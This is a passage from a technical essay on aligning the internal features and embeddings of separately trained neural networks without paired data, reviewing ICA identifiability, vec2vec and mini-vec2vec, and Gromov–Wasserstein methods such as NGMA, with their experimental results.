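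In the earlier estimate for a large dictionary, 16,384 activation rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1%. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 10%, a typical feature would, by the author's own calculation, have about 35 others with rates within 1% (relative) of its own. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.101% takes about 77 million independent tokens per network, before any correction for multiple tests. Chance differences in interference would be about as large as these gaps between rates, so a method that compared projections directly might fail even with unlimited data.

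Graded features also differ in strength, but this would help less in telling apart features within a family, such as letters of the alphabet or days of the week, because they are likely to have similar strengths as well as similar frequencies. Wrong matches might therefore often be between related features, and these errors would be harder to notice.

### Which way is "more"?

Asymmetry is the easiest condition to meet. A feature that is usually zero and sometimes positive has a long tail on one side only. If it is active on 1% of tokens, its skewness is about 9.8. In the interference calculation, this falls to about 0.36 (9.8 divided by 27). With a million independent samples, the standard error is only about 0.002, so the laboratory could easily determine the sign.

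A binary feature that is active on half of all tokens is an exception, because it is symmetric. The difference between two independent features with the same distribution is also symmetric, and it can arise when a network stores two features in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues observed such opposite pairs when they compressed 12 features into 6 to 10 dimensions. Liu and Han allow for a component having two meanings by labelling its positive and negative sides separately.

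### Tokens from the same document

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly tokens in the same document depend on each other by reconstructing each activation as a combination of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the reconstruction explained up to 80% of the variance. About 22% could be explained by chance, because that is how much 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space explain when data is spread evenly in all directions. The rest reflects how much consecutive activations have in common.

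Features differ greatly in how long they last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long an activation stays raised along a latent's direction after the latent becomes active. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the effect lasted longer in natural documents than in texts made of sentences from different documents. Luo et al. then trained SAEs that learn how long each latent persists. Most latents faded quickly, but a few lasted over many tokens and carried information about the subject of the text.

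If the correlation between a feature's values at two tokens k positions apart is r^k, then N consecutive tokens give about as precise an estimate of the feature's average as N(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent tokens. A million consecutive tokens are equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones when r = 0.9 and about 5,000 when r = 0.99.

Features that stay the same throughout a document are the hardest to measure. Liu and Han took their million activations from about 10,000 documents, roughly 100 from each. If 1% of documents are in French, a sample of this size would contain about 100 French documents, give or take ten. That is too few to reliably tell a French feature from another document-level feature that is active in 1.1% of documents, although a million independent samples would be more than enough.

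Suvorikova and colleagues account for this by treating whole documents as the independent samples. In one simulation, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In another, where a few rare documents strongly affected the estimates, the intervals contained it much less often. Rare topics could cause the same problem in feature matching.

Dependence between tokens makes estimates less precise, but it does not change which map the full distributions determine. A difference in token positions is more serious. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, and one of the GPT-2 components that Liu and Han labelled responds to positions near the start of a document. If one laboratory keeps only the beginning of each document and the other keeps whole documents, their source distributions will differ even when the documents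 come from the same population.

Token order could also help tell features apart. Two features may be active equally often, one on scattered single tokens and the other in long runs. If both laboratories had stored their activations in order, they could use this difference. The theorems on network marginals do not use token order.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Evidence from real or simulated features | Consequence if it fails |
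|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | Fails for nested and multidimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues found groups of strongly coupled SAE latents. | ICA may return mixtures of features. The map can still be unique if the joint distribution has no linear symmetry. |
| Full column rank | Probably fails if every nameable feature counts as a source, but correlated features may need fewer dimensions. | An exact alignment map may not exist, although each network's data may still determine its feature directions. |
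| Non-Gaussian sources | Probably holds for most sparse features. Liu and Han found high kurtosis along SAE and ICA directions, but interference can reduce it. | The directions of Gaussian sources remain undetermined. Weakly non-Gaussian ones take more data to find. |
| Distinct distributions | Exact ties are unlikely, but near ties are probably common in large dictionaries. | Features with the same distribution can exchange partners without changing either network's marginal. |
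| Asymmetric sources | Holds for most sparse features that are never negative, but can fail for opposite pairs. | A matched feature may have the wrong sign. |
| Independent samples | Fails within documents, as Lubana and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found. | Estimates are less precise than the number of tokens suggests, but the map remains identifiable. |

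## How well has unpaired alignment of embeddings worked?

Real activations only partly meet the theorems' conditions, but an algorithm can still find the right map on data that no theorem covers. The experiments closest to the two laboratories' problem use embeddings, the vectors a model outputs for a word, a text or an image. Researchers have learned maps between two sets of embeddings without any pairs, then checked the maps against held-out pairs.

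### Word translation

Work on unpaired alignment began with word embeddings, which represent each word by one vector based on the contexts it occurs in. If the English and Spanish vectors form clouds of similar shape, a map that lines up the clouds should send "dog" close to "perro".

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained a linear map against a discriminator to match the distributions of two languages' word embeddings. They then used this rough map to build a synthetic dictionary and refitted the map to it. After this refinement, the method translated words from English to Italian and from English to Spanish more accurately than a strong baseline trained on real translations. At best, it found the correct translation for 83% of words.

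Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that this approach did much worse on some languages with complex word forms, and when the two sets of vectors came from different domains of text or different embedding algorithms. The last result matters most for the two laboratories, because their networks may differ at least as much as two embedding algorithms do. Treating words with identical spelling as probable translations made the method more reliable, but activations have no equivalent of shared spelling.

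### Match, fit and refine

Most later methods have three steps: find a rough initial matching, fit an orthogonal map to it, and alternate between improving the matching and refitting the map. Many of them minimize an objective called Wasserstein–Procrustes, which Edouard Grave and colleagues applied to word embeddings. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, write it as

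Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ‖Wxᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where W is an orthogonal matrix and T is a transport plan from the points xᵢ to the points yⱼ.

Finding either the map W or the matching T is easy when we know the other. For a fixed W, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching. For a fixed T, the best orthogonal map is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of C = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼyⱼxᵢᵀ. Alternating between these two steps never increases the objective.

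Alternating between matching points and fitting a map can still stop at a wrong map. Suppose both data sets consist of the same four points, (1, 0), (0, 1.1), (−1.2, 0) and (0, −1.3), and the true map leaves every point where it is. If we start from a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation, each point lands close to the next point counterclockwise and is matched with it. The rotation that best fits these pairs is the same one, so the procedure stops with a total squared error of 0.12 instead of 0.

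The initial matching is therefore crucial. Matching each point equally with every point in the other set is useless, because C is then zero for centered data. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, first aligned the second moments of the two languages' word vectors, which matches principal directions by variance. In principle this can be enough when the true map is orthogonal. But when Schnaus and colleagues tried such a start on two text encoders, the result before refinement was no better than chance. A method by Mikel Artetxe and colleagues starts from structural similarities between the two sets of vectors. *LNMap* (2020) describes it as by far the most robust for word translation.

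### How vec2vec works

Text encoders produce one vector for a whole passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed vec2vec to translate these vectors between encoders without pairs. They were interested in security because someone who stole a database of embeddings could translate them into the space of a known encoder and extract information about the original texts.

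For each encoder, vec2vec has one small network that maps embeddings into a shared latent space and another that maps them back out. A further network in the middle serves both encoders. To translate, vec2vec takes an embedding in through the first encoder's network and out through the second's. All these networks are nonlinear, and four losses train them together:

- The adversarial loss uses discriminators to make translated embeddings look like real ones, and to make the two encoders' vectors look alike in the shared space.
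- The reconstruction loss penalizes changes to an embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space.
- The cycle-consistency loss penalizes changes to an embedding that vec2vec translates to the other encoder and back.
- The vector space preservation loss is meant to keep the inner products between embeddings consistent after translation.

*Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation with Cycle Consistency* (Mohiuddin and Joty, 2019) added reconstruction and cycle consistency to adversarial word translation, which made training more stable.

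None of these losses measures whether the correspondence is right. If the second encoder's distribution has an orthogonal symmetry, applying that symmetry after the correct translation leaves the distribution and the inner products unchanged, and the return translation can undo it exactly. So a wrong map can score as well as the correct one on all four losses. Preserving all inner products does rule out the nonlinear symmetries that every continuous distribution has, because a map that preserves them must be linear on the data.

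Two other studies show that satisfying such losses is weak evidence of alignment. In experiments with motion data, *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) reports that cycle consistency left two latent spaces in different coordinates. Retrieval succeeded 94–95% of the time after an orthogonal fit, but at most 0.16% without one. Reducing the difference between the marginals still left retrieval without the fit below 3%. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) concludes from experiments with sparse autoencoders that cycle consistency is not a reliable substitute for alignment.

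### Translating between five text encoders

Jha and colleagues used five encoders with 768 coordinates each. Gte, e5 and stella were built on the language model BERT, gtr on T5, and granite on RoBERTa. Each encoder processed a different million texts from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia passages. This puts the experiment in the independent regime, with both sets of texts in each pair drawn from one population.

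To test the method, they translated each text's embedding and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the second encoder. Across the 20 ordered pairs of encoders, the nearest embedding was the correct one for 82–100% of texts, and the average cosine similarity between a translation and its true target was 0.74–0.92.

These scores should be compared with the results of leaving the embeddings unchanged. In six of the 20 cases, both encoders were built on BERT, and the unchanged embeddings already gave the correct nearest neighbor 99–100% of the time, probably because the encoders kept much of BERT's coordinate system. Only the other 14 cases test unpaired alignment. In those, the unchanged embeddings did no better than chance, but vec2vec still found the correct neighbor for at least 82% of texts.

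Jha and colleagues also tried several optimal transport methods on an easier task, in which both encoders had processed the same texts and only the order was unknown. Between encoders with different backbones (the models they were built on), these methods found almost no correct matches, even though their cosine similarities were high. From granite to gte, optimal transport had a cosine similarity of 0.85 but matched 0% of the texts correctly, while vec2vec had a similarity of 0.87 and matched 95%.

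Cosine similarity can overstate how well an alignment works, because all embeddings from one encoder point partly in the same direction. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) estimates that the average embedding accounts for about 30–70% of each vector's norm. A map that returned this average for every text would therefore get a fairly high cosine without distinguishing between texts. Retrieval scores are much more informative because they measure whether the map can match each text to its counterpart.

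Every part of vec2vec seemed necessary. In translation from gte to gtr, removing the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss or the discriminators on the shared space reduced retrieval from 91% to 0%. With a million gtr embeddings, retrieval also rose with the number of gte embeddings, from 1% with 10,000 to 81% with 50,000 and 92% with 500,000. Using a million gte embeddings did not improve it further.

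The maps transferred unevenly to other kinds of text. On tweets, retrieval accuracy among 800 candidates was 53–100%. On medical records, it was 1–60% between encoders with different backbones.

In a test close to label transfer, Jha and colleagues also compared each translated embedding with the second encoder's embeddings of attribute names. On tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24–38% of the time, about as often as when the same encoder had embedded both the tweets and the topics. On medical records, at least one of the ten closest disease descriptions was correct 9–36% of the time for translations between encoders with different backbones, compared with 76–100% for embeddings that needed no translation. The maps therefore preserved broad topics much better than specialized medical distinctions, which were rare in the training texts.

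### A linear map does as well

Dar replaced vec2vec's nonlinear networks and adversarial training with a nearly orthogonal matrix. His method, mini-vec2vec, has the following steps:

1. Subtract each encoder's average embedding and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Group each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, and match the clusters by comparing the similarities among their centers. Repeat this 30 times.
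3. Describe each text by its similarity to the matched centers, and pair it with the average of the 50 texts from the other encoder that have the most similar descriptions.
4. Fit an orthogonal map to these artificial pairs.
5. Translate a sample of embeddings, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest neighbors in the other space, refit, and average the old and new maps. Repeat 50 to 100 times.
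6. Correct the map once more using 500 clusters.

Averaging over neighbors matters because the two sets of texts do not overlap, so the closest matches to a passage may only be passages on similar subjects. Pairing a word with its single nearest neighbor makes sense in word translation, where most words have a counterpart.

Dar held out 8,192 of 60,000 texts for testing and split the rest between the two encoders, about 26,000 each. The correct embedding was the nearest neighbor for 96–100% of the test texts. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

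The table gives the average cosine and the retrieval rate for three of the 20 cases. Dar computed his cosines after removing the average embedding, so they are lower even where retrieval is better.

| From → to | Unchanged embeddings | Optimal transport | vec2vec (Jha and colleagues) | mini-vec2vec (Dar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gte | 0.01, 0% | 0.85, 0% | 0.87, 95% | 0.56, 98% |
| gte → gtr | 0.04, 0% | 0.70, 0% | 0.75, 91% | 0.52, 98% |
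| gte → e5 | 0.68, 100% | 0.84, 100% | 0.87, 99% | 0.61, 100% |

These results suggest that a nearly orthogonal map captures enough of the relation between the encoders to identify individual texts, but they do not show that the relation is exactly linear. If predictions of length 1 have an average cosine of c with their targets, then after the best rescaling they explain a share c² of the targets' squared length. Dar's final cosines were 0.49–0.71, so the maps explained only about 24–50%. As in the experiments on language models, a high retrieval score does not imply a small residual.

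### How often runs fail

Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each pair of encoders, because adversarial training is unstable. To measure the instability, they trained vec2vec 15 times on a pair of encoders with the same backbone and 15 times on a pair with different backbones. Retrieval reached at least 80% in 14 of the runs with the same backbone but in only three of the runs with different backbones.

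At that rate, ten runs would have an 89% chance of including at least one success. But two laboratories without pairs could not measure retrieval, so they would need another way to recognize a successful run. Agreement between runs might help if successful runs find nearly the same map and failed runs find different ones.

Schnaus and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250,000 texts per encoder and averaged over five random seeds instead of choosing the best. For each translated embedding, they measured the share of other texts that were closer to it than its true match, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for chance. Over ten ordered pairs of encoders, vec2vec averaged 0.41, and it was at or near chance for five of them. Its best result was 0.14, from stella to gte, a pair for which Jha and colleagues had obtained perfect retrieval without any translation. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003,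 and GeoWarP, the new method from Schnaus and colleagues, averaged 0.0000.

The main weakness of mini-vec2vec was the pair gtr and gte. Dar found that it often settled on a worse map with 20 clusters, so he used 30 for this pair, but it still failed occasionally. Even then, it found the right text about 90% of the time. Schnaus and colleagues found that, from gtr to gte, mini-vec2vec gave the correct text an average rank of 20.6 among 8,192, with a standard deviation of 36.5 across runs. GeoWarP uses a better algorithm to match the clusters, and its average rank was 1.1.

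Most of this gain came from the initial matching. For this pair, before any refinement, mini-vec2vec's cluster matching placed about 7–8% of other texts closer than the true match, while the better algorithm placed almost none closer. Repeating the clustering also helped. With one round of clustering instead of 30, GeoWarP's initial map placed about 10% of other texts closer than the true match, and results varied widely between seeds.

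The success of these linear methods is good evidence that the embeddings of these five encoders have no troublesome symmetry. With such a symmetry, different runs would have found different maps, and many of them would have failed on the held-out pairs. There is still no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether a new pair of encoders is similar enough to align. Schnaus and colleagues found that standard similarity scores predict success well, but computing them requires matched samples.

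### ICA finds similar axes, but pairs match them

None of these methods recovers sources. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) came closer to the approach of Sturma and colleagues by running ICA separately on word embeddings for seven languages, each with 50,000 words and 300 coordinates. Many of the resulting axes had clear meanings, such as first names, plants, or ships and the sea. The vector for "ferrari" had high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

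The axes were similar across languages. When Yamagiwa and colleagues paired English axes with Spanish ones, each of the first 100 English axes generally correlated strongly with its partner and hardly at all with the others. Axes from principal component analysis matched less well. The researchers also found similar agreement between BERT and a simpler type of word embedding, and among five image models.

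However, they matched the axes by their correlations over paired items, which were translations for the languages and the same images for the five image models. ICA itself used no pairs, so the experiment supports the idea that separately trained models have similar non-Gaussian directions. It doesn't show that the distributions along those directions are distinctive enough to match the axes without pairs.

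Testing that would mean hiding the translations and comparing the distributions of the axes. Two sets of 300 axes require 180,000 comparisons, counting both signs. By the author's calculation, with 50,000 independent samples per language, the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would accept any two axes whose distribution functions differed by less than about 0.018. It might also reject correct matches, because the vocabularies of two languages are not samples from one population. Alternatively, the two approaches could be combined. Dar suggests that ICA axes could replace clusters as the landmarks that a method matches by their relations to each other.

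### From embeddings to internal features

No published experiment appears to have tested unpaired alignment on the middle layers of two language models. In the nearest case, an image–text experiment, Schnaus and colleagues averaged the hidden states of Qwen3-8B over the text it generated and aligned the averages with image embeddings, but the alignment was only coarse.

Text encoders are an easier case because their training directly shapes the distances between texts. Encoders such as e5 and gte learn from similar contrastive losses, which pull the vectors of related texts together and push others apart. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. When they translated between the text encoders and CLIP, which also learned from images, retrieval accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Differences in size seem to matter less, since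 vec2vec reached 92% when translating from gte to a Qwen encoder about 37 times as large, though with only 1,024 candidates.

Training a language model to predict the next token does not directly constrain distances in a middle layer, so the map between two such layers may be far from orthogonal even if it is linear. Whitening would make an exact linear map orthogonal, but it would also change which activations are neighbors and so which clusters a method finds. The embeddings in these experiments were also closer to independent samples than token activations are, because each came from a separate passage.

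Retrieval accuracy is also weak evidence that individual features are matched correctly. Suppose each activation consists of 768 independent sources with variance 1, and a map is perfect except that it swaps the sources for "French" and "dog". The average squared distance from a translated activation to its true target would be 4, compared with 1,536 to the activation for an unrelated text. Retrieval would be essentially perfect and the average cosine about 0.997, but both feature labels would be wrong.

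Refinement would correct such a swap if both networks had processed the same texts, because each translated activation would still be matched with its true partner for refitting. With different texts, there are no true partners. If "French" and "dog" have the same distribution, the neighbors of a translated activation will tend to agree with its swapped values, and refitting will preserve the error.

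Good translation of whole vectors doesn't guarantee that SAE latents correspond. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* reports that training for better translation did not make the concepts in two models more consistent, and training for consistent concepts did not improve translation. Even with a perfect map, the instability that Paulo and Belrose found would limit the agreement between separately trained SAEs. A direct test would score features one at a time, such as by using an unpaired map to transfer a probe for French and testing it on labelled text.

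## Can distances between activations replace source distributions?

Mini-vec2vec finds its starting map by comparing the similarities between cluster centers in one network with those in the other. This only works if texts that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. A family of methods relies on this assumption alone. They match activations by their distances to other activations in the same network, so they don't need independent sources.

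### The Gromov–Wasserstein objective

Let dᵢₖ be the distance between activations i and k in the first network, and d′ⱼₗ the distance between activations j and l in the second. A transport plan T, like the one used earlier to match SAE latents, moves an amount Tᵢⱼ of mass from activation i to activation j. Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) alignment chooses the plan that minimizes

Σ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ,

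where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If the plan matches i with j and k with l, the distance from i to k should be close to the distance from j to l. Unlike the earlier transport costs, GW uses only distances within each network, so unpaired data are enough to compute it.

For example, suppose the first network has three activations P, Q and R, with distances PQ = 3, QR = 4 and PR = 5. The second has U, V and W, with VW = 3, UW = 4 and UV = 5. The sides of length 3 and 5 meet at P in the first triangle and at V in the second, so P matches V. Likewise, Q matches W and R matches U. This matching has an objective value of 0, and every other one-to-one matching has a value of at least 4/9. If both triangles were equilateral with the same side length, all six matchings would have a value of 0, and we could not identify the right one from distances alone.

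If a map of the plane preserves distances, matching three points that are not on a line determines the whole map. But this example assumes that every activation has a true partner in the other network. When the networks have processed different documents, the question is whether the distances and the distribution of activations together determine the map.

### Two coordinate systems for the same data

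Syrota and colleagues answer this question under two hypotheses. The first, which they call the metric manifold hypothesis, is that the data, apart from noise, lie on a smooth, connected and bounded surface with fewer dimensions than the raw data, and cover all of it with a smooth, positive density. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable form a loop in the space of all images. The hypothesis also requires the noise to be small enough that each observation's nearest point on the surface is the one it came from.

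Their second hypothesis is that each network provides coordinates on this surface, much as two map projections do for the same country. A smooth one-to-one function f₁, with a smooth inverse, sends each activation in the first network to the data point it represents. The function f₂ does the same for the second network. The alignment map is then

M = f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁,

which first finds the data point and then the second network's activation for it. The linear map BA⁻¹ has the same form, with sources in place of data points, but here M may be nonlinear.

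If both networks assign the same distance to every pair of data points, M preserves distances. It also maps the first network's marginal onto the second's. A one-to-one map with both properties is called an isomorphism. Without pairs, every isomorphism fits the data as well as M does. Syrota and colleagues prove that the isomorphisms are exactly the maps f₂⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f₁, where S is a symmetry of the data, meaning a map from the surface to itself that preserves both distances and the distribution. M is therefore identifiable if and only if the identity is the only such symmetry. This condition parallels Gulrajani and Hashimoto's criterion for linear symmetries. Requiring S to preserve distances rules out most of the nonlinear symmetries that every continuous distribution has.

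They also prove that having no symmetry is generic. An arbitrarily small change can make any density on the surface asymmetric, and an asymmetric density stays asymmetric under small enough changes. For example, every rotation preserves a uniform density on a sphere. Adding a small bump of density leaves only the rotations about the axis through the bump's center and the reflections in planes that contain this axis. A second, smaller bump off the axis leaves only the reflection in the plane that contains the axis and the second bump's center, and a third bump off that plane breaks this last symmetry. On other surfaces, a few bumps likewise reduce the symmetries to a finite number, and further bumps break those.

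Conversely, a slight change to an asymmetric density cannot make it symmetric. A candidate symmetry that moves points far would change the original density by at least some fixed amount somewhere, and a very small rotation would change it at a nonzero rate with respect to the angle. A slight change to the density cannot cancel either effect.

This theorem shows that exact symmetries are exceptional, but it doesn't rule out near-symmetries, which may look exact in a finite sample. Distances can also fail to distinguish sources that have the same distribution. If "French" and "dog" were independent sources with the same distribution, and exchanging them changed no distances, the exchange would be a symmetry, and neither distances nor source distributions could tell them apart.

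### Which distances do two networks share?

Euclidean distances agree only if M is a rigid motion, meaning a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. Most linear maps are not rigid. For example, the map in the first section sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), which doubles its length. Whitening would solve this problem if the linear model held exactly, but it can't correct a nonlinear relation.

Suppose the data vary in a single quantity t, which the first network represents as t and the second as t². Data points with t = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced in the first network, but in the second they lie at 1, 4 and 9, with gaps of 3 and 5. Syrota and colleagues therefore use the pullback metric, which measures how far the data point f(y) moves when the activation y moves. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f at y, a small step v has length ‖Jv‖, and the distance between two activations is the length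 of the shortest path between them. In the second network, y represents the data point √y, so the pullback distance from 1 to 4 is √4 − √1 = 1, and from 4 to 9 it is also 1. The pullback distance between two data points is the same in all networks that satisfy the two hypotheses, whatever their architecture, loss or training data.

To compute the distance between activations, we need a decoder that turns activations back into data, and a way of measuring distances between data points, such as pixel differences. The middle layer of a language model has no such decoder, and it is not obvious that texts form a smooth surface. We could instead measure how a step in activation space changes the model's next-token probabilities. But that would ignore anything the later layers don't use to predict the next token, so the function f might no longer be one-to-one.

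Some training losses produce shared Euclidean distances but remove the information needed to identify M from them. Contrastive losses push representations towards a uniform distribution on a sphere, and some other self-supervised losses push them towards a standard Gaussian. If two networks reached either target, M would not be identifiable, because every rotation preserves both the distances and the distribution. Trained networks don't seem to fully reach these targets, since mini-vec2vec could align the contrastively trained encoders e5 and gte.

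### Matching points by their distance distributions

Because a solver can miss the best solution to the GW objective, Syrota and colleagues begin with an easier problem. For each activation, they compute the distribution of its distances to all the others, then match activations whose distributions are similar. This resembles how Sturma and colleagues match sources, except that it matches individual activations. In the triangle example, the distances are 3 and 5 from P, 3 and 4 from Q, and 4 and 5 from R, so the distance distributions distinguish all three points.

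This is a linear program, so a solver can find the global optimum. However, the distance distributions contain less information than the full table of distances. Syrota and colleagues construct an asymmetric density on a torus where almost every point has the same distance distribution as some other point. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. By their bound, a test on 2,000 points at the 5% level needs about 900,000 reference points to be sure of detecting a smallest gap of 0.01 between distribution functions.

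Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment (NGMA) starts from the linear program and shifts to the GW objective in four stages. It then fits a small neural network to the resulting matching in each direction and penalizes both networks for changing pullback lengths.

They first tested these ideas on a sphere, with 2,000 points per side and a known rotation of 60 degrees. With independent samples, the linear program recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees for the two densities with three bumps, but the error stayed large for the uniform density and for a single bump. When the second sample was a shuffled, rotated copy of the first, recovery was exact for all four densities. For one of the three-bump densities, they also ran GW without the linear program on up to 256 points per side. In 4 to 8 of 10 runs at each size, the result was more than 90 degrees off. The combined method had no such failures with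 eight or more points.

### Experiments on images and cells

For images, Syrota and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short vector and decode it again. Training pushes these vectors towards a chosen distribution, called the prior. All the networks for a data set were trained on the same images, but the two samples used for alignment had no images in common. Each sample had 3,000 images for MNIST (digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and 7,500 for CelebA (faces). The table shows how often a test image's translated vector was closest to the same image's vector in the other network, among 10,000 candidates (19,962 for CelebA).

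| Data and priors | NGMA (Syrota and colleagues) | GeoWarP (Schnaus and colleagues) | Rigid map fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, both Gaussian | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, different priors | 95.5% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| FashionMNIST, both Gaussian | 71.9% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| FashionMNIST, different priors | 87.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CelebA, both Gaussian | 80.4% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
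| CelebA, different priors | 81.8% | 75.7% | 99.0% |

When the priors differed on MNIST and FashionMNIST, even a rigid map fitted to true pairs did badly, so the main obstacle was the shape of the map rather than the lack of pairs. For these networks, pullback distances had a correlation above 0.97, compared with 0.71 (MNIST) and 0.61 (FashionMNIST) for Euclidean distances. Using Euclidean distances in the GW step reduced NGMA's score on MNIST from 95.5% to 14.6%. The same change made no real difference when both networks had a Gaussian prior.

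On CelebA, NGMA succeeded in 28 of 35 runs across all pairs of priors. In the other seven, it sent most faces to their mirror images. Flipping a face from left to right gives another plausible face, so the flip is a near-symmetry of the distribution. After such a failure, a laboratory without paired data would see that the distances agree and the distributions almost match, but it would label right-facing faces "facing left".

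Syrota and colleagues trained pairs of models of single-cell gene activity on separate sets of lung cells, then aligned each pair using 3,000 cells per side, again with no overlap. At best, NGMA found the true partner of 38% of 10,000 held-out cells, compared with one in 10,000 for random guessing. The nearest cell was of the right type about 90% of the time. NGMA failed in most runs when it used Euclidean distances. These results are good evidence that alignment doesn't require shared training data, although all the cells came from the same tissue.

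NGMA requires both representations to have the same number of dimensions, which was only 16 or 32 in the image experiments. The recovery guarantees apply to global optima, which the solver may not reach. With independent samples, the theory shows that the optimum approaches the true map as the data grow, but gives no useful estimate of how much data this takes. In practice, NGMA approximates pullback distances by measuring along straight lines instead of shortest paths, and the guarantees do not cover this approximation.

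### Do different networks learn the same distances?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even across different kinds of data such as images and text. If this convergence extends to the distances between activations, GW alignment should become easier as models improve.

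*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity scores exaggerate how much networks' representations converge. With a fixed number of samples, wider networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs, so there are many chances for a high score. The paper corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which samples were paired and measuring how high the scores rose by chance.

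After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global scores disappeared. Image and text models still agreed on which items were near each other, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confused whether agreement is local or global with whether it concerns neighbors or distances. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their texts. As a global counterpart to nearest neighbors, it used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. Agreement on nearest neighbors and agreement on the tree both survived the correction for chance and generally grew with model size.

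They then gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(d/d′)|/τ), where d and d′ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The neighbor score fell to 39.2% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and to 5.8% at τ = 0.01, and the figures for the spanning tree were similar. By the author's rough calculation, lengths that typically differ by about 15% would produce results like these.

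Errors of that size can lead GW to a wrong matching. In the triangle example, this would happen if the second network stretched the side of length 3 by 15%, to 3.45, and shrank the side of length 4 by 15%, to 3.4. With thousands of points, many such errors may cancel out.

These results are weaker evidence about two language models, whose distances may agree better than those of an image model and a text model. They also concern Euclidean distances, which Syrota et al. do not expect to match. You et al. tried another metric, based on how the data vary around each point, and agreement was slightly worse, but this was not the pullback metric.

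### Matching images and text without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether image and text models share enough structure to be matched without paired examples. For each class, such as cats, they averaged the embeddings of many images and, separately, those of text descriptions. They then looked for the one-to-one matching that best preserved the similarities between classes within each model. The image and text sets contained the same classes, so every class had a correct match.

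The number of possible matchings grows from about 3.6 million for 10 classes to more than 10³² for 30. A leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers developed a solver whose memory use grows with the cube of the number of classes instead of the fourth power. They tested 33 vision models and 27 language models on four data sets and found better-than-chance matchings for many sets of classes. However, accuracy depended heavily on which classes they included, and they developed a way to select sets that were likely to work.

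GeoWarP, the later method from Schnaus and colleagues, works with individual images and captions instead of class averages. It first matches 30 cluster centers on one side to 30 on the other, which is approximately a GW problem with 30 points, however large the data set is.

They tested GeoWarP on 21 pairs of vision and language models using MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and fitted the map on separate photographs and captions. On average, 15.4% of candidates were closer to a translated embedding than its true match was, compared with 22.3% for mini-vec2vec and 50% for guessing. At 15.4%, the true match would rank about 155th among 1,000 candidates. The figure for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, was 0.06%. When the captions used for fitting came from a different data set, GeoWarP's figure rose to 23.6%, which is still well below 50%, so the method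 does not depend on hidden pairs.

The maps were more useful for broad categories. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, matching each translated image to the closest class name was right 47.4% of the time on average. For the model pair used in the 2025 study, the maps reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method, even though that method had fitted its matching directly to CIFAR-10.

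Schnaus and colleagues found that image and text models matched more consistently in their coarse clusters than in their local neighborhoods. The spanning-tree results suggest that networks can group items similarly at both scales, so this finding may be compatible with the emphasis Gröger and colleagues place on local neighborhoods. A map based on coarse clusters might transfer the label "animal", but probably not "poodle".

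## What happens when the inputs differ in kind, and how many pairs repair it?

Two laboratories that sample different documents from one population will measure slightly different source distributions, but the differences shrink as they add data. If one samples contracts and the other samples news stories, the distributions themselves differ, and the difference remains however much data they add. Mismatched text hurt unsupervised word translation. Such a mismatch can also produce a wrong alignment even when the linear model holds exactly and each network meets every condition that a laboratory can check.

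### A wrong match that fits perfectly

Suppose that features X and Y are each either on (1) or off (0), and that both networks represent them linearly and without noise. Network 1 processes corpus A, and network 2 processes corpus B. The two features are active together equally often in both corpora, but their own rates differ:

| Feature | Network 1 (corpus A) | Network 2 (corpus B) |
|---|---|---|
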